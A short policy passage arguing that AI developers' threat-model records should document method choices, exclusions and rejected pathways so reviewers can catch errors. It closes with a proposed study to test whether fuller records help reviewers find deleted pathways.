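If a standard leaves the choice of method open, a developer could choose a poor one, record it faithfully and still meet the standard. Reviewers would therefore need the power to demand a second analysis with a different starting point, and some authority would have to support them if the developer refused. Small companies would also find the work expensive. Regulators could limit the cost by requiring fuller records and more reviewers for products that can do more damage. Microsoft similarly recommends that outside scrutiny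 increase with risk.

Several bodies could begin without waiting for agreement on a method such as STRIDE or STPA. The European Commission's AI Office could publish a form for the scenarios and pathways that companies already have to report. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord in January 2027 could require a record of exclusions and rejected pathways.

Better records should help reviewers find mistakes, but this prediction still needs testing. In a fairly small study, researchers could take 20 finished threat models, delete one important pathway from each, and give half the reviewers the full record and the other half only the final list. If the reviewers with the full record did not find more of the missing pathways, there would be little reason to make every developer keep a full record.
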